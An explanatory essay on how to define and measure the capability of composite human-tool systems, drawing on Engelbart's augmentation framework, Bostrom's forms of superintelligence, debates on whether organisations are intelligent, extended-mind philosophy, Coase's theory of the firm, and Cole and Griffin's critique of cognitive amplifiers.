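# Measuring the capability and growth of composite human-tool systems

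## What is a composite human-tool system?

A composite human-tool system, or composite system, is one or more people together with the tools, networks and outside labour they use on a task, analysed as a single unit. Engineers have used the idea since the early 1960s to ask how computers could make people better at hard intellectual work. Philosophers and forecasters have since used it to ask whether a well-equipped person, a company or the whole internet amounts to a superhuman intelligence, and how fast such a system might be growing. Both groups have to decide what belongs to the system and what it would mean for the system to become twice as good.

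*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) offers a useful first example, an imagined architect who designs a building for a steep hillside with the help of a computer. Douglas Engelbart was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, writing for the US Air Force's research office when almost nobody had a computer to themselves. His architect sits at a screen three feet on a side and works with a computer called the "clerk". He types in a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch concrete walls, and the clerk redraws the structure in perspective. He checks whether sun reflecting off the windows could blind a driver on the road above, and the clerk calculates that one window will throw strong glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He then has it trace the daily movements of everyone who will use the building, to find where people will get in each other's way. An architect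 with paper and enough patience could probably do all of this, though perhaps few would have checked the windows for glare.

The computer is the first of three relevant additions, and the second is a network. Engelbart's architect has a rudimentary network. He stores the design and his reasoning on a tape, which a builder, a client or another architect can load into their own machine and annotate. An architect today sends the file in seconds and searches catalogues from around the world while waiting for a reply. The third addition is outsourced work. The architect pays an engineering firm for the structural calculations and a freelancer for drawings to persuade the client, and perhaps has an AI service draft the planning application.

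Each addition makes the building better or gets it finished sooner, but also makes it harder to say whose achievement it is. The system boundary defines which people, machines and services count as parts, and the facts of the case allow more than one boundary. The engineering firm and its software, for example, could be included or left out. The choice affects the measurements. If the system is only the architect and his computer, the firm's forty hours of work are something he bought, but if it also includes the firm, those hours count as the system's own effort.

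### Engelbart's unit

Engelbart called his version of the composite the H-LAM/T system, which stands for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. Artifacts are physical objects, from chairs to computers. Language covers both the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols attached to them. Methodology is the procedures and strategies a person uses to organise work on a problem. Training develops the person's skill with the other three until they are of practical use.

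Engelbart's own example of writing an office memo makes the letters easier to follow. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a revised version of the report, Engelbart (1963) sorted the processes in a person's repertoire by where they happen. Some take place entirely inside the human body, some run in the artifact without human intervention, and some are composite, combining both. A writer can plan and compose a short memo mentally, so only the typing and distribution are composite. Planning a long memo involves notes and successive drafts, so the thinking is composite too. The system also needs a way to call up the right step at the right moment. Engelbart called this the executive capability and located all of the system's methodology there.

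Engelbart's main reason for improving the whole system, rather than just building a better typewriter, was that a change in one part alters what the other parts are good for. He imagined a writing machine with a stylus that could copy lines from old drafts into new ones. The copying itself saves some retyping, but a writer who can easily rearrange a draft can also put thoughts down in any order, then keep more elaborate files, and then take on arguments that were previously too complicated to manage. *Augmenting Human Intellect* describes such a change as propagating up and down a hierarchy of capabilities, including into abilities that the person already had but could not use. Testing the copying device in isolation would miss nearly all of these effects.

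Engelbart also thought that raw brainpower was seldom the constraint, writing that a given person's intellectual effectiveness "has little likelihood of being intelligence limited". He offered no measurements for this strong claim, but it explains where he looked for gains, and he held to a version of it for decades. In a 1998 talk, published in *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999), he said that no gadget had ever made a real difference until people's habits, language and procedures had adapted to it.

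The 1962 unit is smaller than the composite system defined above. Its only physical components are one human and that human's artifacts, and Engelbart explicitly set aside the value that people get from cooperating through speech and writing. He mentioned hired help only as a metaphor, comparing the layers of planning and supervision inside one person's work to a chain of contractors and subcontractors. In the 1998 talk he used a larger unit, the organisation. He proposed drawing an "envelope" around an organisation and watching how it dealt with the outside world, how well it understood events, how quickly it decided and how well it learned. He thought an observer who did this would soon get some sense of its "collective IQ", but he didn't give a procedure for scoring it.

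Two other writers of the period had related ideas. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, argued in 1956 that if intellectual power is the ability to select well among possibilities, a machine could amplify it as an engine amplifies muscle. Engelbart credited Ashby with the term "intelligence amplifier".

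### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart expected the gains in intellectual effectiveness to be comparable to the gains in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. He had no unit for measuring intellectual effectiveness, though travel has an obvious one. He conceded that no existing theory was adequate to evaluate the whole system's performance and that progress would depend on experiment.

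In his first experiment, Engelbart demonstrated what happens when a tool gets worse. The computer writer Ted Nelson pointed out in *Computer Lib/Dream Machines* (1974) that Engelbart did this because he had no improved system to show yet. Engelbart reasoned that brains as good as ours could have evolved in a world where the handiest writing instrument was as unwieldy as a brick. He and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick and timed the writing of one seven-word sentence, "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization." *Augmenting Human Intellect* gives the times, and the ratios in the last column are calculated from them.

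| Way of writing the sentence | Seconds | Time relative to ordinary handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 | 1 |
| Brick pencil, large script | 42 | 2.1 |
| Brick pencil, normal script | 65 | 3.25 |

This experiment is small, with one timing for each condition and no repeats, but its design is good because it keeps the task the same, changes the tool and records the difference. Researchers now often use "uplift" to mean the gain in performance from doing the same work with a tool rather than without it. The typewriter's uplift over handwriting is close to a factor of three. This factor is meaningful because time is a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so one duration can be three times as long as another.

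Engelbart's timings don't show that a person with a brick pencil is a third as capable as a person with an ordinary one, because the ratio applies to only one task. If the task had been to sketch a floor plan, the typewriter would have come last. The timings also don't isolate the effect of the tool, since the typewriter's seven seconds depend on somebody having learned to type, and Engelbart noted that the brick tired the "untrained" hand. Nor do they measure quality. Writing large with the brick saved 23 seconds, but it used more paper and was less neat.

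Engelbart's larger inference was from writing to thinking. He argued that a civilisation whose writing tools were as unwieldy as bricks would probably have kept its records in a very different form, experimented less with sophisticated new ideas and ended up with different concepts. The argument is attractive, but he timed only the handwriting, and he offered the rest as just "a little intuitive substantiation" of his hypothesis that the means of handling symbols shape both language and thought.

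### Capability, intelligence and unaided ability

Much of the disagreement about composite systems at least starts with how people use words. Capability is what a system can achieve with all the resources it has, while unaided ability is what a person can do without tools or helpers. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2015), in notes for a discussion of Engelbart's report, illustrated the difference with two multiplications. Most people find 427 × 784 hard to do in their heads and 721,269,127 × 422,599,421 far harder, but both become easy with pencil and paper. Nielsen found it strange that wood pulp and graphite could produce more intellectual capability. He wanted to know which problems such tools help with, how much they can help, and when they get in the way.

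A pencil and paper are little help with long multiplication to someone who never learned the method. Unaided ability is therefore a less natural baseline than it sounds, because taking the pencil away leaves the method, the number system and the years of schooling in place. Engelbart counted all of these as augmentation. *The Augmentation System Framework* (1988) quotes his later definition, in which an augmentation system comprises everything that can be added to a human's genetic endowment to extend basic human capabilities. By that definition, anyone who can read is already augmented, even when tested without tools. The usual convention removes the tools and helpers but leaves the education, and comparisons made that way are still useful as long as everyone follows the same rule.

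Intelligence is the disputed term. On a narrower definition, it is how well a system learns, reasons and solves new problems relative to the resources it uses. On a wider definition, achieving more across a broad range of intellectual tasks makes a system more intelligent, regardless of the resources it uses. Suppose one architect designs a good building alone with a pencil, and another designs an equally good one with a computer and a staff of ten. If neither could do better, the two systems have the same capability for that job. The wider definition gives no reason to rank one above the other, but on the narrower definition the lone architect's system seems more intelligent.

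Engelbart was drawn to both readings. His group had joked about building an "intelligence amplifier" but at first rejected the phrase, because they hoped only to match existing human intelligence better to its problems. He later changed his mind, deciding that the new system would "exhibit more of what can be called intelligence than an unaided human could". He added that this did not raise anyone's native intelligence and that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole H-LAM/T system. In support, he argued that the intelligence of a complicated computer program cannot be found in the machine's basic commands, circuits or transistors, and depends on how the parts are organised. He supposed that the same was true of nerve cells in a brain, and the same reasoning can be applied to a person with a filing system. The argument works well against anyone who insists that intelligence must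 be located in a single component, but it has much less force against someone who accepts that intelligence depends on organisation and still wants to count the resources.

### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave widely used names to three forms of intellect beyond the human level. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book that year, summarised them in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. It does best on work that can be split into parts, and it improves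 when members are added or better organised.

Bostrom's forms differ in direct reach, his term for the tasks each excels at immediately. They have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually create the others.

The collective form resembles an architect with a network and hired help, and Bostrom counted networks and organisations among the possible routes to superintelligence. As Grace recounts in *SRG 4*, he expected systems of connected people to become more capable through better communication channels, better-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways of pooling information, and he named the internet as a candidate. Grace added changes that seem to have made organisations "smarter" in the past, including writing, printing, currency and better governance. Most of her list would fit under Engelbart's language, artifacts and methodology. Bostrom treated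 this route as a future possibility, but some writers hold that a superhuman composite of this kind already exists.

Grace doubted that the collective form is a separate way of being better. A baker can improve by baking faster, by baking more or by baking better cakes, and having colleagues seems to be a means to those ends. She gave the example of looking up a fact online. A person sped up tenfold finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel are only a little faster than one. Companies and governments are also slow compared with the people in them. A shop employee can stop a thief at once, but the company may have taken months to decide to put the employee by the door. Her one reservation was that groups bring together different knowledge and approaches, though she thought a single fast mind could also vary its approach over time.

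Engelbart's definition of increased capability included quicker solutions, better solutions and solutions to problems that previously seemed insoluble. Speed can be measured with a stopwatch, but quality is harder to measure. As Grace observed, it isn't obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of an intellect by some factor. She also looked for evidence on how much more intelligent human systems become as they add people, and found studies of productivity by team size and city size but little that answered the question.

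One of the projects *SRG 4* suggests is finding a good way to track the "intelligence" of social networks over time. It describes a general sense that groups of humans are the level at which everything has improved so much since 1000 BC, and says it would be nice to know how that is progressing. It asks, "Is GDP a reasonable metric?" Gross domestic product, the market value of everything an economy produces in a year, covers the people, the tools and the hired help together, but it also rises when more people do the same work as before.

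## Do people, computers and hired help form a single intelligence?

People who think humans and their tools form a single intelligence often point to things that no individual could make, such as a modern microprocessor. One person could do all the intellectual work of designing an early chip, but chip firms now combine many specialists with design software and with emulators, which imitate an unfinished chip so that engineers can test it before a factory makes it. Some participants in online debates about superintelligence argue that no number of unaided people, however clever, could do this work, so the firms must already be superhuman intelligences. On this view, people fail to notice because they keep redefining intelligence as whatever humans still do best, and they stopped counting chess once machines started to win at it.

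A rough calculation supports the claim about numbers. Suppose a chip has a billion logic gates, the tiny circuits that turn input signals into an output, and updates all of them three billion times a second. Suppose also that a person can work out one gate's output every second. Checking one second of the chip's operation would take three billion billion steps, which would take eight billion people about twelve years without sleep. Real chips leave many gates idle at any moment, but even a tenth of the work would take everyone on earth more than a year, and the engineers would want to repeat the test after each design change.

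The conclusion is harder to accept, because the comparison takes computers away from the people but not from the firm. It shows that people with computers can do things that people without them can't, which nobody disputes. The firm couldn't produce a modern chip without its suppliers either. A chip designer typically licenses its software from one company and pays another to manufacture the chips, and the manufacturer relies on lithography machines that it couldn't build itself. If an engineer isn't the relevant intelligence because he can't do the job alone, then the firm and the manufacturer aren't either, and the only candidate left is a large part of the world economy.

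*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper about how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, describes human organisations, almost in passing, as superintelligent. It suggests that their advantage comes from working in parallel, which gets around the limits on one person's time and attention, and from specialisation, which lets a varied group do things that a group of identical members couldn't. Both explanations fit the chip firm well, but neither is a reason to think that its specialists form one intelligence rather than many working to a schedule.

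### The organisation and its computers

Sebastian Benthall argued that organisations in general have intelligence in a 2012 LessWrong forum post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*. He defined an organisation as a group of people coordinated somehow, together with the information technology they use, which is close to the definition of a composite system. His reasons were that economists already model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations have a great deal of power to bring about what they prefer.

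Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group, raised the main objection in conversation. He reserved the term "superhuman intelligence" for an agent at least as good as humans at nearly every human skill, including social manipulation, composing music and proving theorems. Some organisations beat the median person at particular tasks, such as digging oil wells, but he didn't think any organisation was as good as people at everything. He added that organisations inherit the limits of their members, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

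Benthall replied that only the skills relevant to an entity's own goals should count, so an oil company's inability to compose music should not count against it. He also thought the remark about skulls overlooked the warehouses of computers that many organisations already have, and pointed out that cloud computing makes it hard to say where a computation begins and ends in space.

His answer about computers is good, since there is no obvious reason to count a firm's people but not its machines. His answer about goals is too permissive. A chess program is better than any human at the only thing it was built to do, so by this rule it would count as broadly intelligent, and perhaps a good thermostat would too. A test that judges each system only on its own specialty can't distinguish general intelligence from narrow intelligence.

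A better reply is that an oil company that needed a symphony could commission one. Benthall came close to saying this when he noted that organisations can outsource their AI research to other organisations they are intertwined with. Commissioning would give almost any rich organisation the generality that Muehlhauser asked for. But it would do the same for a rich individual, and paying for a symphony doesn't obviously make someone more musical.

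### A threshold that moves

Katja Grace raised a different difficulty in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*. Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence compares it with any current cognitive system, which includes today's companies and states. An existing organisation can never qualify, because it would have to vastly exceed itself. Grace doubted that a concept could play an interesting role in reasoning if the level it marked varied between kinds of entity or changed over time. She also thought that if something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, we should at first expect something similar when an organisation reaches it.

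Another participant answered that humanity is clearly superintelligent compared with one person, and that Walmart and South Korea are far more general than any living human. In this participant's view, Bostrom passes over them because he is mainly interested in a system that could become unbeatable by all its rivals, and neither Walmart nor South Korea looks likely to. That seems right about Bostrom's interests, but the claim about generality contradicts Muehlhauser, and neither he nor the participant offered a measurement. They may have been answering different questions. Muehlhauser was asking what an organisation actually does well, while Walmart looks very general if one asks what somebody on its payroll could do.

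A moving threshold also makes growth hard to measure. If a runner's speed is always stated as a share of the current world record, the runner can get faster every year and keep the same score because the record is improving at the same rate. A fixed reference, such as one unaided person or the organisations of a stated year, would avoid this.

### Scribes, religions and collective stupidity

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, makes perhaps the broadest claim that they do. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports on a November 2025 talk in which he argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. His examples were corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which have capabilities that individuals lack. That test is very easy to pass, because even two people carrying a piano have a capability that neither has alone.

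In the discussion afterwards, Weyl suggested a stricter test. He thought it mattered less whether a system completes a task in a human-like way than whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by an internal logic. His example was Japanese factories after the Second World War, where managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which the workers used to improve their own steps. Such a factory seems more like a single unit than two people with a piano.

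He also stressed the importance of common knowledge, which is information that everyone has and knows everyone else has. The Columbia Data Science Institute reports that in a December lecture he described societies whose members are individually well informed but misjudge what others believe, and so become less able to act together. If he is right, a composite system can lose capability while every person in it gains information, and an inventory of its people and equipment would not show the loss.

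Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in their *Science* essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, that human intelligence has always been collective. They describe earlier "intelligence explosions" as the appearance of new social units of thinking, through larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. In one example, a Sumerian scribe ran a grain accounting system without understanding its role in the wider economy, and they call the system "functionally more intelligent than he was". They expect the next explosion to come from "centaurs", shifting combinations of people and AI agents, with each person joining and leaving several in a day.

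Some of their evidence comes from inside AI systems. In an earlier study, they and their colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better on hard problems when those steps resemble an argument between several points of view. Strengthening this pattern showed that it contributed to the models' accuracy. This is decent evidence that disagreement helps reasoning within a single model, but it has little bearing on whether a company thinks. The scribe is also a weaker example than he seems. He didn't understand the grain economy, but it isn't clear that anything else in Sumer did either, so the claim depends mostly on the word "functionally".

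Evans and colleagues also offer less support than they might seem to for the idea of a single growing intelligence. They think intelligence has many dimensions and depends on relationships, and they deny that it is one quantity that must be above or below human scale. They compare its growth to that of a city and explicitly reject the idea of a single "meta-mind".

In a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme replied that groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity, which might now balance their collective intelligence. A past surplus of collective intelligence would then explain the knowledge that people have fed into AI, but neither people nor AI agents would get much further. He cited diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. Holme admitted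 that nobody knows which account is true, and that he was arguing by analogy with human society, which he thinks researchers should stop doing.

He objects mainly to the forecast. The grain system could outperform its scribe even if hiring a thousand more scribes would have made it worse. But he also gives a good reason not to estimate a composite's intelligence by counting the minds in it.

### Otto's notebook

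Weyl and the *Science* essay treat large groups as wholes without saying much about what makes something part of a group. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term "ontological individualism" for the usual assumption in AI debates that whatever has intelligence must be an individual. It notes that most AI benchmarks test single agents working alone. Without this assumption, a group can count as intelligent, but there must be some other way to decide where the group ends. Philosophers have worked for almost thirty years on a much smaller version of this problem involving one person and one notebook.

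*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind but about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button. They also found that players often turn a shape on the screen to see whether it will fit, as well as to get it into position, so pressing the button is part of how they work out where it goes.

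Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would probably accept the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and the button performs the same computation. The only difference is that the button is outside the skull, and excluding it for that reason assumes the answer. They concluded from cases like this that a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it functions as a process we would readily call cognitive had it happened in the head. Philosophers now call this the parity principle.

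Clark and Chalmers's better-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she consulted her memory. They added a twin Otto, identical from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the only present difference that explains this is the address written in his notebook.

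Clark and Chalmers considered Otto's notebook a clear case of an extended mind for four reasons. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he trusts that information automatically, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They were unsure whether past acceptance was necessary.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in this argument. The first is that equipment outside the brain, such as a calculator that someone keeps clipped on and uses all the time, can be part of a person's processing. The second, which Gertler considers more contentious, is that a particular belief can be outside the brain. The case for composite systems needs only the first claim, because we can ask what an architect and his computer can design without deciding what they jointly believe.

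In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa also attack the claim about processing. They open by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer on Clark's behalf that it was coupled to the mathematician. They object that he and others observe a close interaction between an object and a thinker, then conclude from this that the object is part of the thinker. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. For example, the nerves leading to a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle.

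Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition involves representations whose meaning doesn't derive from social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means something because people have agreed how to use letters, whereas a thought about a tree has meaning without any such agreement. They also argue that brains, on present evidence, process information by different principles from DVD players, digital cameras and the usual combinations of brain and tool. They concede that cognitive psychology has no well-established theory of what cognition is, so a critic can reject their mark without contradicting settled science.

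Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the arguments mostly showed two sides failing to communicate, though they had a couple of real disagreements. The dispute matters less for measurement than its intensity suggests. Adams and Aizawa can accept that a mathematician gets more sums right with a pencil. On their view only the mathematician thinks, but the mathematician and pencil together can still be a good unit for measuring capability. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a position of this kind, embedded cognition, whose supporters do not accept that parts of the environment are literally parts of the mind.

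A freelancer's thoughts don't get their meaning by convention, so she has the proposed mark that the notebook lacks. That makes her a thinker, but it gives no reason to call her part of her client's thinking. A theory of whether one mind can extend into a notebook may not explain whether two minds can form one.

### A ship's navigation team

In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a team bringing a large naval vessel into port. Sailors on either side of the ship sight landmarks and report the compass bearings by telephone. Another sailor writes the bearings in a log, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. The lines cross at the ship's position, and the team repeats the process every few minutes. In open water, where there is more time, one sailor can do all of these jobs, but close to land nobody could keep up alone.

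Hutchins treated the team and its instruments as a single cognitive and computational system, and distinguished the system's cognitive properties from those of any member. A sailor can take a bearing without knowing where the ship is, and the plotter can use it without seeing the landmark. In an earlier article, which AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* summarises, he pointed out that members know something of each other's jobs, so one can notice or make up for another's mistake. An organisation chart with one box for each job would not show this overlap.

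The team also has no obvious centre. Clark holds that the living organism remains the core of an extended system even when the thinking spreads beyond it. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this view and considers systems in which a machine is at the centre and the people online extend it. When an architect hires a freelancer, he may regard her as an extension of his practice, while she regards him as a source of work and instructions for hers, and neither description seems more accurate.

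Hutchins chose a case that favours the view that groups can be cognitive units. The sailors work on one ship, under one chain of command, with equipment designed for the task, and they all want to avoid running aground, whereas most composite systems are much more loosely organised.

### A laptop, a search engine and a freelancer

The examples suggest at least three tests for whether parts make up one system. The first is reliable access, meaning that the resource is there when needed and the user trusts it. Otto's notebook passes this test. The second is integration, or how closely the parts respond to each other during the work. Clark and Chalmers describe a two-way interaction in which removing the outside component lowers performance, as removing part of the brain would. The third, from the literature on organisations, is shared goals, meaning that the parts are working towards the same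 result.

| | Reliable access | Integration | Shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | High, as long as it has power | High, since each keystroke changes what the user sees and does next | No goals of its own to conflict with the user's |
| Search engine | High with a connection, though users should check the results | Moderate, in short exchanges that can redirect the work | Partial, since the company behind it also wants to sell advertising |
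| Freelancer | Limited to the hours she agrees to | Low if she works from a written brief, high if she works alongside the client | Partial, since she also has to earn a living and may have other clients |

The laptop best meets the criteria for being part of a person's mind. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers already thought that information in certain computer files might qualify as part of a person's beliefs. They expected the internet to fail on several counts unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with the technology and trusting. Many smartphone users now fit that description. But a search result still fails the requirement that the user accepted the information in the past, because the user has usually never seen it before. A search engine therefore looks more like outside processing than like Otto's store of beliefs.

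An AI service that drafts text is harder to classify, because it produces material that neither the user nor anybody else had stored. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for such cases, which they place between creation that a person steers from within and processes that extend outside the body. If they are right, there are more options than placing the service inside or outside the user's mind.

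Whether a freelancer counts as part of a client's mind depends heavily on the arrangement. Clark and Chalmers saw no reason in principle why one person's mental states couldn't partly consist of another's, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. They suggested a very interdependent couple and, for narrower purposes, a secretary, an accountant, a collaborator or even a waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes. A freelancer who has worked with the same architect every day for ten years would meet these conditions more easily than a new employee.

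The tests can also give conflicting results. Two chess players are closely integrated, since each responds to the other's every move, but they want opposite results. Two strangers who give to the same charity share a goal but never interact. All three tests also come in degrees, and the literature gives no threshold for how much integration makes two systems one. The tests are therefore good for comparing arrangements, but they can't determine whether a given arrangement is a single system.

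### The outsourcing problem

It would be simpler to include everything that a person can call on, which in practice means everything that money can buy. Suppose a client has a budget *B*, and a list of purchases *x* at prices *p* leads to a result of quality *Q*(*x*). The capability of the composite system is then the best result the budget allows:

*C*(*B*) = the maximum of *Q*(*x*), where the total cost *p·x* is no more than *B*.

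The client's own skill hardly matters in this formula. A trained architect and a person who has never drawn a floor plan have the same capability if they have the same budget for a house design, because both can hire the same architecture firm. If either wins the lottery, the winner's capability rises. If freelancers cut their rates, everybody's capability rises, though nobody has learned or invented anything.

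Measuring by budget is partly reasonable, since money lets people achieve more. But the formula also assumes that the client spends it well. Somebody has to choose the architecture practice, explain what the house is for and notice when a drawing is wrong, and the trained architect would probably do all of this better. An inexperienced client can hire an adviser, but then has to choose the adviser. That judgement is the hardest part of the client's contribution to buy, and a measure based on budget leaves it out.

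Adding several systems together can also count shared members twice. Suppose two architects each work 40 hours a week and share a freelancer, who works 20 hours for each of them. The three people work 120 hours in total. If each architect's system includes all of the freelancer's hours, each system has 80 hours and the total is 160, because her 40 hours are counted twice. Dividing her hours between the two systems gives 60 hours each and the correct total.

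Hours already worked can be divided between systems, but capability concerns what a system could do. In an emergency, either architect might buy all 40 of the freelancer's hours, so each system could reach 80, but not both in the same week. Cloud computing raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because many customers could each rent far more machines than they normally use, but they couldn't all do so at once. Adding up what each customer could do would count the same machines repeatedly. The centaurs that Evans and colleagues describe would be even harder to add up, because people and AI agents would change groups throughout the day.

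Leaving things out can mislead as well. In the comments under Benthall's post, readers argued over research which found that some measures of a city's output grow faster than its population. One reader pointed out that a growing city needs more food from outside and more roads to its neighbours, and guessed that the advantage would disappear if the calculation included them. He gave no figures, but the point is sound, since a system can look increasingly efficient simply because the calculation omits resources it uses from outside its boundary.

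National accountants deal with a similar problem by crediting each firm only with its value added, which is roughly its sales minus what it bought from other firms. The same rule would credit the freelancer's drawings to her and the rest of the design to the architect. This prevents counting the same output twice, but it doesn't measure what either of them could have done.

### Where firms stop

The economist Ronald Coase offered one possible boundary in "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), though he was asking why firms exist at all if markets are so good at coordinating people. He answered that using a market has costs, because somebody has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each piece of work. An employer avoids many of these costs by hiring people who agree, within limits, to do as they are told. But managing people has costs too, and they tend to rise as the firm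 grows. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as buying the same thing on the market or leaving it to another firm.

Using this as the system boundary puts the architect's employees and his own computers inside, and the freelancer and the engineering firm outside. One advantage is that an observer can apply it without a theory of mind, because payrolls and invoices already record which side most work falls on. Another is that each hour of paid work belongs to only one firm. The boundary also roughly follows a difference in how people coordinate, by instruction inside the firm and by price outside it.

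Coase's boundary between firm and market doesn't settle whether the firm is one intelligence. A contractor and an employee may do identical work, and their contracts don't show how closely either one's thinking fits with the client's. The boundary also helps little with a person who belongs to no firm, or with volunteers who write software together without exchanging money. Rented computing is hard to place too, because a cloud server may be as closely involved in the work as a laptop but is legally a purchase.

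The boundary also moves for reasons that have little to do with capability. If online marketplaces make freelancers cheaper to find, a firm may close its drawing office and buy the drawings instead. Its payroll shrinks and it seems to have lost an ability, although it still helps produce the same buildings. If the architect hires the engineers whose firm used to do his structural calculations, his system seems to grow, even though the same people still do the calculations. Tracking a composite system over several years would therefore require keeping the boundary fixed or reporting separate figures for work done inside it and work bought from outside.

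## Does a tool make its user more intelligent or only more capable?

A sceptic can agree that an architect with a computer and hired help achieves far more than one without, and still deny that any of this has made the architect more intelligent. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. With a tool, a person can achieve more than the same person can without it.
2. The tool does this by changing the task that remains for the person, who learns and reasons no better than before.
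3. Becoming more intelligent means getting better at learning, reasoning and solving new problems with given resources.
4. So the tool makes the person more capable, but not more intelligent.

Tools help their users, but whether they also change the user's own reasoning is a factual question that psychologists have only partly answered. Whether a well-equipped person counts as more intelligent depends on how we define intelligence, and people can choose different definitions.

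### Amplifying and reorganising

The psychologist Jerome Bruner thought of culture as a supply of amplifiers, techniques that increase their users' mental powers. He and Michael Cole gave mathematics as the example in 1971, but Cole later grew uncomfortable with the word "amplifier". In *Cultural Amplifiers Reconsidered*, Cole and Griffin (1980) pointed out that an electronic amplifier makes a signal stronger without changing its shape, so a weak 60-hertz signal comes out as a strong 60-hertz signal. They argued that intellectual tools do not work this way.

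In their example, a twelve-year-old who is allowed to write down a long list of words recalls more of it than a university student who is not. Judged by the score alone, the child has a much better memory, but the child is writing and reading while the student is memorising. They argued that the pencil raised the score by reorganising the activity and "did not 'amplify' a fixed mental capacity".

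Cole and Griffin took this way of thinking from the Soviet psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Alexander Luria. Luria liked to compare mental functions to breathing, in which different combinations of parts can produce the same result. If the diaphragm stops working, the muscles between the ribs take over and oxygen still reaches the blood.

Cole and Griffin also questioned how psychologists tested people. Suppose two groups are equally good at finding deer, but one hunts with bows and the other with rifles. The rifle hunters will shoot more deer in November, but nobody would conclude that they are better at killing deer with their bare hands. Researchers studying how schooling affects the mind made roughly this inference. They typically gave people tasks without the tools that schooling had taught them to use, and treated the scores as a measure of general mental power. Cole and Griffin accepted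 that a bow hunter might learn to creep closer to the prey and would keep that skill without the bow, but they doubted that such changes were general.

Their best evidence is an experiment by Ward and Jenkins on whether seeding clouds makes it rain. Some participants learned about the cases one at a time: it rained and the clouds were seeded, it stayed dry and the clouds weren't seeded, and so on. Fewer than one in five drew the correct conclusion. Other participants saw the same information in a table with two rows and two columns, and they almost always got it right. These invented figures show why a table helps so much:

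| | Days with rain | Dry days |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds seeded | 15 | 10 |
| Clouds not seeded | 9 | 6 |

It rained on 15 of the 25 seeded days and on 9 of the 15 unseeded days, which is 60% in both cases, so the seeding made no difference. Someone who hears about the days in sequence may well remember the 15 apparent successes and lose track of the rest, since people are especially likely to forget that something didn't happen. Cole and Griffin concluded that there was no need to suppose that literacy had changed how people process information in general, because the benefit appeared only when people had the tool with them.

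Roy D'Andrade found that people rated others' behaviour accurately when they filled in the rating form while watching. After even a short delay, their ratings were influenced more by the meanings of the words on the form. For example, they might rate a friendly person as helpful because the two words seem related.

These results show that educated people reason badly without the right tool, but they don't show that education has no general effect. A closer test in Liberia found that literate and non-literate adults made the same kinds of mistakes in remembering short stories. It covered only one kind of memory, though, and Cole and Griffin conceded that schooling has effects beyond school tasks.

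Other writers still use "amplify". Levinson (2023), a linguist who studies culture, divides tools into those that amplify the body, such as levers and jet planes, and those that amplify the mind, such as slide rules and computers. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Cole and Griffin accepted that tools can amplify the product. They wrote that reading and writing had reorganised how they produced their own chapter, and left readers to decide whether the result was any better.

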